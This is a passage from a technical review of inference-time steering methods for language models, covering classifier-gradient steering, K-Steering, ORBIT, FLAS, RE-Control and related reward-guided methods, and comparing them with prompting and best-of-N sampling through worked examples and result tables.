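h ← h + α ∇s(h)

Here s(h) is the classifier's score for the attribute, and the backward pass covers only the classifier. The layers above then process the changed hidden state as usual. The keys and values they compute from it enter the cache, so the change also affects later tokens.

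In a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 1.1 million weights. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier add roughly 0.03% to the model's computation per token, whereas PPLM with a discriminator needs 42 passes through the whole model.

A classifier gradient taken at a single layer carries less information than PPLM's. PPLM's gradient passes through the transformer, so it reflects how the model responds to a change in the cache. A single-layer gradient shows only how to raise the classifier's score at that layer, and the change may have little effect on the layers above.

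### A linear classifier gives a fixed vector

A linear classifier computes the score

s(h) = w · h + b

The derivative of this score with respect to each entry of h is the matching entry of w, so the gradient is w for every hidden state. The update becomes h ← h + αw, which adds the same steering vector whatever the text. No backward pass is needed because the gradient is already known.

With two classes, the probability of the attribute is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and the gradient of its logarithm is

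∇ log p = (1 − p) w

Only the gradient's length now depends on the text. It is greatest when the classifier gives the attribute a low probability, and it shrinks as p approaches 1. Dividing the gradient by its length, as PPLM does for discriminators, would remove this difference too.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the hidden state (1, 0) has a score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65, so the gradient of log p is (0.21, 0.28). The hidden state (−2, 0) has a score of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23, so its gradient is (0.46, 0.61). The second gradient is about twice as long, but both point in the direction of w.

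With three or more classes, the gradient of log p for class a is w_a − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ. The probabilities pⱼ depend on h, so the gradient's direction can change with h. The gradient of the class's logit is still the constant w_a.

PPLM's discriminator is also linear. PPLM's updates vary with the text only because the gradient passes from the discriminator back through the transformer's non-linear layers to the cache.

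This derivation also applies to some methods that look more elaborate. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, steer the attention queries of one layer. They convert the queries into a sparse code z, average the codes of example texts to get a centre cⱼ for each class, and follow the gradient of

log P(a|z) = log [exp(−‖z − c_a‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖²)]

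The term ‖z‖² appears in every exponent and cancels, which leaves a linear classifier. With two classes the gradient is 2(1 − P)(c₁ − c₂), so the code moves in the direction from one class average to the other, however many steps the method takes. One test, on paths through a grid, had three targets (short, safe and long), so the direction could change between steps.

### When the direction depends on the text

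A fixed vector fails if texts with the attribute form separate groups. Suppose the attribute is strong emotion, with delighted texts near (3, 1), furious ones near (−3, 1) and neutral ones near (0, 1). The emotional texts have the same average as the neutral ones, so a steering vector computed as the difference between the averages is zero. Any other fixed vector that moves a neutral text towards one group moves it away from the other.

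A network with two hidden units can separate emotional from neutral texts:

s(h) = max(0, h₁) + max(0, −h₁)

At (0.5, 1) only the first unit is active and the gradient is (1, 0). At (−0.5, 1) only the second is active and the gradient is (−1, 0). A step of length 2.5 takes the first text to (3, 1) and the second to (−3, 1), so each reaches the nearer group.

With ReLU units, the gradient of a logit stays constant as long as the same units are active. A larger ReLU classifier therefore amounts to a large set of steering vectors, and the hidden state determines which one applies.

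*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without training a classifier. It scores a hidden state by its average similarity to stored examples with the attribute, minus its average similarity to examples without it. If the similarity is a dot product, the gradient of this score is a fixed vector, the mean of the examples with the attribute minus the mean of those without it, but if the similarity falls off with distance, nearby examples count most and the direction depends on the hidden state.

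A steering direction that varies with the activation h normally has to be recomputed for every token. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, found one exception, the quadratic score hᵀWh + w · h, with W symmetric. Its gradient is 2Wh + w, and a developer can multiply this formula into the weights of a neighbouring linear layer in advance, so that steering needs no extra computation. They proved that no smooth score of higher degree allows this. Because the method changes the language model's weights, the model is no longer frozen.

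They also tested whether it matters that the direction varies with the text, by steering one attention head of Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The quadratic classifier scored 20.4%. With its direction fixed at the average over the training examples, it scored 13.5%, about the same as a linear classifier (13.3%), so its gain over the linear classifier came from adapting to the text. But steering along the difference between the class averages, which is also a fixed direction, scored 18.8%.

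### Accurate classifiers can steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found a gap similar to the one between the last two numbers when it compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma-2 models. A linear classifier and the difference in averages were about equally good at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.940 and 0.942 out of 1. When used as steering vectors, with the strength tuned for each concept, the classifier scored 0.098 out of 2 and the difference in averages scored 0.239.

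A classifier's weights depend on how reliably each number separates the classes, as well as on how far apart the class averages are. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear classifier for bell-shaped classes, the Fisher discriminant, divides each difference by its variance:

w ∝ (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

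The first coordinate differs more between the classes, but it is noisy, so the classifier relies mainly on the second. The two directions are 56 degrees apart. Adding w greatly changes the second coordinate, which is a small but reliable sign of the attribute, and barely changes the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at equal side effects, measured as the KL divergence that steering caused on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The exact best direction varied more. For sentiment, a direction between the extremes steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference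 in averages, but much or all of this gain disappeared when they used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that limiting a classifier to directions that affect the layers above substantially improved steering, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. PPLM doesn't need this restriction because its gradient already passes through those layers.

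### K-Steering

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) extended the single-layer design to several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, uses one classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and an output for each attribute. They trained it on the hidden state at the last position of each text but used it to steer every position, including mid-sentence positions unlike those in its training data.

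To steer, K-Steering computes the loss

L = −(average logit of the wanted attributes) + (average logit of the unwanted ones)

and moves the hidden states against its gradient. It can repeat the step, multiplying the step size by a decay factor each time. Because the loss uses logits instead of log-probabilities, the push doesn't fade once the classifier assigns the attribute a high probability, and only the step size and the number of steps limit it.

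The averages also include all positions, which Oozeer and colleagues say lets the method take the whole sequence into account. But the classifier scores each position separately, so the direction of each position's update depends only on its own hidden state.

For removing an attribute, they use a different rule that needs one gradient and no step size. If v is the gradient of the unwanted logit, then

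h ← h − 2 [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

This reflects h across the plane perpendicular to v. With v = (1, 0), it turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1), whereas removing the component along v would give (0, 1). However, the rule doesn't check the sign of that component, so a hidden state that starts at (−3, 1), already pointing away from the attribute, ends at (3, 1), pointing toward it.

Few earlier steering datasets had several attributes that one response could combine, so Oozeer and colleagues built two that do. ToneBank has 1,184 questions to answer in tones such as expert, casual or cautious. The paper gives the number of tones as six in the main text but defines five in the appendix. DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten rhetorical styles, such as appealing to precedent or shifting the burden of proof.

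The main baseline was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference in averages for each attribute and takes the mean of these vectors when there are several. For each combination, a search found the largest step size at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. A separate classifier on the model's final layer then measured how much the probability of the wanted attributes rose. These are the results for one gradient step at one layer:

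| | Tones, OLMo-2-7B | Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | Tones, Mistral-7B | Debate, OLMo-2-7B | Debate, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| One attribute, K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two attributes, CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Two attributes, K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three attributes, CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
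| Three attributes, K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering led in every case except two tones on Mistral, although the paper describes it as ahead there too. It also matched or beat a method that finds steering vectors without labels. Its advantage was largest for a single attribute, and neither method had much effect with three.

The measure may favour K-Steering, because the classifier that scored the results had the same architecture as the one that steered. GPT-4o-mini independently judged the generated text, but only for the combinations where the classifier showed the largest differences. It preferred K-Steering in 10 of 15 comparisons. With three attributes, it preferred CAA in three of five.

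Other tests also gave mixed results. When both methods steered all layers of Llama-3.2-3B between pairs of debate styles, each did better on two pairs and they tied on two. The reflection rule removed six of ten debate styles better than the usual method, which subtracts a fixed direction, but it did no better on any of the tones. On 171 general-knowledge questions, each of the two models tested had the same average accuracy, to three decimal places, with and without K-Steering. K-Steering may be harmless, or it may have hardly changed the models' behaviour on those questions.

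### ORBIT's objection

Once trained, K-Steering's classifier can steer towards any combination of its attributes. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) object in *ORBIT* that the classifier works only for those attributes. Adding or replacing one requires new labelled data and retraining.

Their own method, ORBIT, starts from the difference in averages for each attribute, scaled to a unit vector bₖ. For each token it computes

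gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ)

which is zero if the hidden state already points towards attribute k and grows the further it points away. ORBIT adds up the vectors gₖbₖ to get a target direction. It then takes the part of the hidden state that lies in the space of the attribute directions, turns it to the target without changing its length, and leaves the rest alone. An optional extra push helps when that part is small.

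ORBIT uses no backward pass, but its target direction is the gradient of a score with no trained parameters, −½ Σₖ max(0, −h · bₖ)². The direction therefore depends on the text.

The objection is partly about convenience, since ORBIT still needs contrasting examples for each new attribute and K-Steering's small classifier takes little computation to retrain. The test results are a more serious challenge. GPT-4o-mini rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly each response showed the wanted attributes. The traits in the table come from a second collection that includes humour, deception and sycophancy.

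| | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, one trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one tone | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, three tones | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |

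ORBIT scored highest in 16 of the 18 settings that Ghasemi and colleagues tested. CAA beat K-Steering in 17 of the settings and tied with it in the other, whereas Oozeer and colleagues found that K-Steering beat CAA.

On Qwen, K-Steering's scores and the coherence of its text were almost the same as with no steering. This suggests that the search chose a layer or step size with very little effect. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest another reason for the weak results on traits, which is that the model's safety training counteracted the steering. ORBIT also intervened in every layer, whereas K-Steering and CAA intervened in a few at most. The comparison shows that K-Steering is hard to set up well, but it's weaker evidence about classifier gradients in general.

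### Against a plain prompt

A user can also ask the model for a tone instead of steering it. Oozeer and colleagues don't report how prompting compares with steering, although they used prompts asking for each tone to generate the examples for computing the CAA vectors.

AxBench made the comparison for other steering methods. It gave each response three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

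| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 and 0.731 | 1.075 and 1.072 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.637 and 0.641 | 0.602 and 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.633 and 0.509 | 0.630 and 0.401 |
| Difference in averages | 0.297 and 0.178 | 0.322 and 0.158 |
| Linear classifier's weights | 0.095 and 0.091 | 0.108 and 0.099 |

The two numbers in each cell come from tests on two different layers and sets of concepts. Prompting did much better with the larger model, while the fixed vectors did about the same. With every steering method, steering more strongly made the model follow its instructions less well, the same trade-off as with PPLM's step size.

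Later studies narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many separate features, and came close to LoRA's score by choosing the features more carefully. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting was still strongest on AxBench, but its steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Many of AxBench's concepts are topics, which are easy to request in a prompt.

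Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, were the first to report a learned steering method that consistently beat prompting on AxBench. Their method, FLAS, trains a network to output a direction of movement, or velocity, v for the hidden states h at time t, given a written description c of the concept. It then takes N steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The total time T sets the steering strength, and the number of steps N is normally 3. If v depended only on the concept, the steps would add up to one fixed steering vector. For the smaller Gemma model, the network has 97.6 million parameters and was trained on texts showing about 16,000 concepts.

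On concepts that were not in its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 with the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the 9-billion-parameter model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. FLAS is clearly ahead on the smaller model, but the two methods are about equal on the larger one. The difference there is only 0.022, while the 95% interval for the smaller model's score extends about 0.05 either way, and the prompting scores came from earlier work, probably on a different sample of concepts.

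FLAS needs only a description of each new concept, which avoids the retraining that Ghasemi and colleagues object to in K-Steering. However, each new language model needs its own network, and performance depends on training with a wide range of concepts. FLAS scored higher than prompting only once Jin and colleagues had trained it on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

### What a curved path means for a single gradient step

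Jin and colleagues examined the paths of hidden states in a ten-step version of FLAS. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, then bent towards separate regions. At higher strengths, the cosine similarity between early and late steps was below 0.25, an angle of more than 75 degrees. The direction also varied between tokens. The total movements of two tokens in the same text had an average similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

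Suppose the useful path goes one unit east and then three units north. A single step of four units along the initial gradient goes four units east and not north at all. A larger step makes this error worse. If classifier gradients follow paths like this one, a single step could move every text in roughly the same direction and miss what distinguishes the concept.

But the layers above receive only the endpoint, so the curve itself isn't essential, and a network could in principle predict the whole movement at once. FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, still better than prompting on the smaller model. It scored 0.970 with two steps and 1.015 with three. Extra steps therefore help, but much of its advantage over fixed vectors doesn't require a curved path.

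With a classifier, the natural remedy is to recompute the gradient after each small step, as PPLM does. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) describes a method of this kind, ODESteer, which follows the gradient of the log ratio between the densities of hidden states with and without the attribute. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's logit equals this log ratio plus a constant, so the two have the same gradient.

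K-Steering's results suggest that repeating the gradient step may not be enough to improve steering. On six pairs of debate styles, three to eight small steps gave scores of 0.57 to 0.80, about the same as one large step with a wider search over step sizes. When the steps were too large, the text became incoherent within a few steps. One possible reason is that each step moves the hidden state further from the classifier's training examples, to a region where a high classifier score no longer means that the text shows the attribute.

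FLAS trains its directions on the text the model goes on to produce. During training, gradients pass back through the layers above the edited one, so the network can learn how those layers respond to the edit. Users don't need to run a backward pass during generation.

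## Reward gradients on the last hidden state

Classifiers can often recognise a topic or tone from a few words, but whether an answer is helpful or harmless depends on the whole response. Developers usually measure these qualities with a reward model trained on human preferences, which gives each finished response a single score. The simplest way to use a reward model without retraining the language model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N unsteered responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A gradient method is worth using only if it outperforms best-of-N for the same amount of computation.

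Since 2024, several methods have steered towards a reward by editing the pre-logit hidden state, the last vector before the token scores. If oₜ is this vector at position t, and W and b are the weights of the output layer, adding a steering vector uₜ changes the next-token distribution to

softmax(W(oₜ + uₜ) + b)

No transformer layers lie above the last hidden state oₜ, so computing the gradient requires backpropagating only through a small network attached to oₜ or through the output layer. Unlike PPLM's cache shifts, though, the edit affects only the one token sampled from oₜ.

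### Predicting the final reward from one state

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced a method called RE-Control, which treats text generation as a system that a controller can nudge at every step. They trace the idea of perturbing activations back to PPLM. Their objective is to maximise

E[R] − λ Σₜ ‖uₜ‖²

where R is the reward for the finished response and λ sets the penalty for large steering vectors. The reward arrives only at the end, so RE-Control needs a way to judge an unfinished response. It trains a value function V, a small network that predicts the final reward from the current hidden state. For the unsteered model, the correct values satisfy

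V(oₜ) = E[V(oₜ₊₁)] before the last token, and V(oₜ) = r at the last token

where r is the reward model's score. If three quarters of the continuations from a state earn a reward of 4 and the rest earn 0, the state's value is 3.

To create training data, Kong and colleagues had the frozen model write one response to each training prompt and scored it with a reward model. They used two datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples, each a conversation with two possible replies, one of which people judged more helpful or harmless. SHP has 349,000, taken from Reddit questions and the votes on their answers. The network has two or three layers with 4,096 units each. At every token except the last, it is trained to match its own prediction at the next token. At the last token, it is trained to match the reward.

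During generation, RE-Control starts with uₜ = 0 and repeats

uₜ ← uₜ + α ∇V(oₜ + uₜ)

between 30 and 200 times per token, depending on the model and dataset, with a step size α between 0.2 and 1. The update has no λ term. Kong and colleagues rely on small steps and a limited number of them to keep uₜ short.

Each edit lasts for only one token, but changing one word can redirect a whole answer. In one RE-Control example, a user asks Vicuna-7B for the easiest way to lie one's way to the top of an organisation. With and without steering, the model begins by writing that there is no easy way to do so, followed by "as". The unsteered model then writes that it depends on the company and lists tactics such as exaggerating one's skills. With RE-Control, the next words are "ethical and honest behavior is typically expected of leaders", and the rest of the answer argues against lying.

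The value function has two likely weaknesses, which Kong and colleagues don't measure. First, it predicts the reward if the unsteered model finished the response, but RE-Control keeps steering, so the predictions may become less accurate as the text changes. Second, the hidden state also contains information about the conversation so far. If polite questions tend to receive high-scoring answers, the gradient may push the state towards representing the user as polite, whether or not they were. This would raise the predicted reward, but only the part of the push that alters the next-token probabilities can affect the response.

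### RE-Control's results and running time

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the model's response higher than the one people had preferred in the dataset.

| | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Prompt | Token ranking | RE-Control | RE-Control with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
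| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 56.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |

The prompt asked for helpful, detailed and polite answers. It was nearly as effective as RE-Control for Vicuna on SHP, but combining them worked better than either alone in every row. RE-Control also beat the fixed steering vector by 5 to 14 points. However, the fixed vector came from a linear regression that predicted the reward from the prompt's hidden state alone, and regression weights often make poor steering vectors. A stronger fixed vector might have narrowed the gap.

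Token ranking scores several candidate tokens at each step with the same value function, but doesn't use its gradient. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it scored one point below RE-Control, a difference of about three of the 300 prompts that GPT-4 judged. It took 32 hours to generate the test responses, compared with 0.85 hours for RE-Control and 0.60 hours without steering.

RE-Control is fast because its three-layer network is small. For Vicuna, the network has about 34 million weights, 0.5% as many as the language model. Thirty updates, each with a forward and a backward pass, should therefore add about 30% to the computation. The measured increase was 42%, although Kong and colleagues call the difference negligible at the batch size they used. Falcon needed 200 updates and took 2.9 times as long as without steering, which is still far less than the roughly 40-fold slowdown of PPLM with a discriminator.

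RE-Control can still fail in the same way as PPLM. As the step size grows, the reward rises and then falls. With too many updates, coherence and diversity drop almost to zero, which Kong and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation of the reward. They choose the step size and number of updates on 1,000 validation prompts, using the sum of average reward, coherence and diversity.

The study has no best-of-N baseline. Based on the measured running times, an equal-time comparison would let best-of-N generate only one to three responses.

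### Adding preference pairs

Preference datasets contain pairs of responses, but RE-Control's value function learns only from individual scores. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, added two terms to its training loss:

L_margin = −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected))

L_reg = (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

Here σ is the logistic function, and V is evaluated at the last token of each response. The margin loss is 0.69 when the two responses in a pair have equal values, 0.31 when the preferred one's value is 1 higher, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. The other term keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred response, to discourage over-optimisation. The steering step is the same as in RE-Control.

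Three language models judged 1,000 responses per dataset against the human-preferred ones. Each cell shows the win rate with RE-Control and then with Pref-CTRL.

| | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 66.8 → 73.5 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 53.5 → 53.7 |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 79.8 → 80.4 | 74.8 → 76.4 | 60.9 → 61.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 81.9 → 82.9 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 73.3 → 74.6 |
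| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 85.5 → 85.7 | 84.0 → 84.3 | 73.1 → 73.6 |

Every change is an improvement, but the median gain is only about half a point. The largest gain, 6.7 points, shrinks to 0.2 when GPT-5.1 is the judge. The paper marks all but one of these gains as statistically significant, including three of 0.2 points, but that is a net difference of two responses in 1,000, which is too small for a paired test to detect. The results on datasets not used to train the value function are more convincing, because Pref-CTRL also led by about two points in all six of those comparisons.

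The results also raise doubts about using reward to compare steering with fine-tuning. In Kong and colleagues' tests, RE-Control earned a higher average reward than Vicuna fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model's weights on preference pairs. Ashrafi and colleagues also found a higher reward for RE-Control on HH-RLHF, at −5.41 against −5.59 for DPO, but all three judges preferred DPO, by 3 to 8 points. Steering may raise the reward model's score more than it improves the answer.

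Ashrafi and colleagues acknowledge that the step size and number of steps need careful tuning and may vary across domains. They used 100 steps per token throughout, with a step size of 1 for SHP and 0.5 elsewhere. On HH-RLHF, reward was fairly stable near the best settings and fell when either value was higher.

For Hermes-3 on HH-RLHF, they also report win rates of 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1% for best-of-N, and 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6% for Pref-CTRL. They don't state N, so we can't tell from these results which method is better when both use the same amount of computation. By the same count of operations as before, 100 steps would roughly double the computation needed for generation, so a fair comparison would use an N of about two.

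### Taking the gradient through the reward model

A method can avoid training a value function by running the backward pass through the reward model itself. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, do this with a method called SEA. It edits the logits of every token in a complete response at once, so the reward model always has a finished response to score. Starting from a response that the language model wrote, SEA repeats

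y ← y + η ∇[log π(y|x) + α r(x, y)] + noise

where y stands for the logits, x is the prompt, π is the frozen language model and r is the reward. This is a Langevin update with the noise that PPLM leaves out. To get a gradient, SEA treats each position as its most probable token in the forward pass and as a softmax blend in the backward pass. Every step needs gradients through two large networks, but because SEA handles all positions together, the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of the response.

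Yuan and colleagues measured running time as well as quality. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on 520 harmful requests. A separate classifier judged the responses.

| | Seconds per request | Memory per GPU | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 7.3 | 27.7 GB | 8.9% |
| Best of 128 | 11.3 | 35.2 GB | 7.1% |
| SEA, 10 steps | 5.8 | 48.1 GB | 4.0% |
| SEA, 50 steps | 9.2 | 48.1 GB | 3.9% |

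SEA did better than best-of-N here in the same or less time, though it needed more memory. Most of the improvement may not come from the reward gradient. On a 1-billion-parameter model, SEA reduced harmful responses from 66.0% to 5.6%, but a version without the reward term still reduced them to 19.6%, which is more than three quarters of the full reduction.

The best-of-N baseline may also have been weak in some of the tests. On competition mathematics, the average reward fell from 6.19 for a single response to 4.84 for the best of eight. It should have risen if all the responses came from the same distribution, so the drop suggests that best-of-N used different sampling settings that produced worse candidates. SEA's accuracy on those problems was 32.0%, compared with 27.5% for the single response and 16.0% for the best of 64. Because the best-of-N candidates may have been worse, SEA's lead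 is not clear evidence that gradients search better than sampling. On grade-school mathematics, where best-of-N behaved as expected, SEA scored 58% and the best of 64 scored 57%.

### Searching with random noise

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, use neither a value function nor a backward pass. Their method, AISP, works on one prompt at a time. It keeps an average steering vector uₜ for each position in the response, all starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

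1. It draws 32 sets of random vectors vₜ from a normal distribution centred on uₜ.
2. It adds each set to the pre-logit hidden states while the model writes a response, always taking the most probable token.
3. It scores the 32 responses with the reward model.
4. It replaces each uₜ with a weighted average of the 32 vectors used at that position.

The weight of response i is

wᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/λ − penaltyᵢ)

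where the penalty discourages the search from moving far from the unsteered model. It is zero in the first round. With λ = 0.3, one of the published settings, three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 responses.

AISP estimates a gradient from samples rather than computing it directly. Without the penalty, and with enough samples, the change in uₜ is proportional to the gradient of log E[exp(r/λ)], a smoothed version of the reward. As λ approaches zero, all the weight falls on the response with the highest reward, so a single round of AISP becomes best-of-N in which random vectors make the responses differ.

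AISP's steering vectors depend on the position in the response but not on the words before it. If one sampled response has a verb as its tenth word and another has a noun, AISP averages their tenth vectors anyway. RE-Control avoids this problem because it computes a new vector from the current text.

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-N, allowing each method 1,024 responses per prompt. AISP earned a higher average reward than best-of-N with ordinary sampling in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, although it trailed in the early rounds. The two methods were closer when GPT-4 judged the responses. Averaged over the 12 combinations, it preferred AISP 42.6% of the time and best-of-N 37.6%, and called the rest ties.

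Part of AISP's lead in reward may come from fitting the reward model too closely. Kanai and colleagues scored every final response with UltraRM, but in half of the tests they used a different reward model, Eurus, to guide the search. AISP's average lead was 0.53 when UltraRM also guided the search and 0.20 when Eurus did.

They also tested RE-Control, which scored far below best-of-N, for example −5.67 against −1.78 for Vicuna-7B on SHP. But RE-Control generated only one response, while best-of-N generated 1,024. In Kong and colleagues' own tests with the same model, dataset and reward model, unsteered Vicuna scored −5.68 and RE-Control scored −5.38. RE-Control may therefore have had almost no effect in the later test, although the two studies used different samples of prompts.

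AISP's calculations add about 1% to the time for a round, but its rounds must run one after another, while best-of-N can generate all its responses at once given enough hardware. Processing several prompts together uses hardware that would otherwise be idle. In a test with 32 responses per prompt, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt and best-of-N took 6.83. Grouping prompts of similar length lowered AISP's time to 7.38 seconds.

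### Why equal lengths can have unequal costs

RE-Control's objective penalises a steering vector by its squared length, and AISP's penalty also depends on length. But two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the text. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, replace squared length with

½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

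p is the unsteered next-token distribution, diag(p) is the matrix with p along its diagonal, and F is the Fisher information matrix of the output layer. The penalty equals half the variance of the logit changes Wu, weighted by token probability. For small u, it approximates the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. The same quadratic formula did this for PPLM's cache shifts, but here computing the gradient requires only the output layer.

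Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Row of W |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| no | 0.49 | (−1, 0) |
| zebra | 0.01 | (0, 1) |

The vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same length, so a squared-length penalty is the same for both. The vector (0.1, 0) raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. The average change is 0.001 and the average squared change is 0.0099, so the variance is about 0.0099 and the variance penalty, which is half the variance, is 0.00495. The vector (0, 0.1) changes only the logit of "zebra". Its variance is 0.01 · 0.99 · 0.1² = 0.000099, and its variance penalty is 0.00005. The variance penalty for (0.1, 0) is 100 times as large because that vector shifts probability between two likely tokens, while (0, 0.1) hardly changes what the model will write. A vector that raised every logit equally would have zero variance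 penalty because it would not change the probabilities.

The approximation becomes less accurate as the vectors grow:

| Steering vector | Penalty ½uᵀFu | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.00495 | 0.00492 |
| (1, 0) | 0.495 | 0.323 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00495 | 0.00969 |

At length 1, the penalty is higher than the true value for the vector that affects "yes" and "no", and about half the true value for the vector that affects "zebra". The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on how far a strong intervention changes the distribution.

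### How MISVO uses the penalty

Entesari and colleagues call their method MISVO, for minimally invasive steering vector optimization. Like AISP, it optimises one vector per position for each prompt and runs in rounds. In each round the steered model writes K responses, and MISVO estimates the reward gradient as

gₜ = (1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) Wᵀ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and R̄ᵢ is the average reward of the others. The vector eᵢ has a 1 for the token that response i used at position t and 0 elsewhere, and pᵢ is the steered distribution at that point. The product Wᵀ(eᵢ − pᵢ) is that token's output row minus the average row. A response that scores above the others therefore pulls the steering vector towards the tokens it used, and a response that scores below them pushes it away.

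This is the REINFORCE estimator again, and subtracting the average reward makes it less noisy without introducing bias. As with PiLM, the reward can come from any program, such as one that runs unit tests on generated code. MISVO then updates each vector:

uₜ ← uₜ + η(gₜ − λFuₜ)

MISVO estimates F from the first round of responses, before any steering, and keeps that estimate throughout. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, F would have nearly 17 million entries at each position, so MISVO computes the product Fu directly from W and p instead of storing F.

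Penalising each position separately ignores how changing one token affects the context in which the model predicts later tokens. Entesari and colleagues proved that, for responses of a fixed length, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' size. The result applies only to small interventions and doesn't bound how errors accumulate over many rounds.

### MISVO against best-of-N

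The tests covered four models and two tasks. In the preference task, the models answered 500 prompts from SHP, and a reward model scored the answers. In the code task, they attempted 120 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, and the reward was the percentage of unit tests that a program passed. All three methods generated the same number of responses per prompt, and the score is the highest reward among them, averaged over prompts. For AISP on code, the table shows the better of two settings.

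| | Responses | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters) | 256 | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preferences, Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 256 | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preferences, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 1,024 | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preferences, Phi-4 (14 billion) | 1,024 | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Code, LFM2.5 | 256 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Code, Gemma 3 | 256 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
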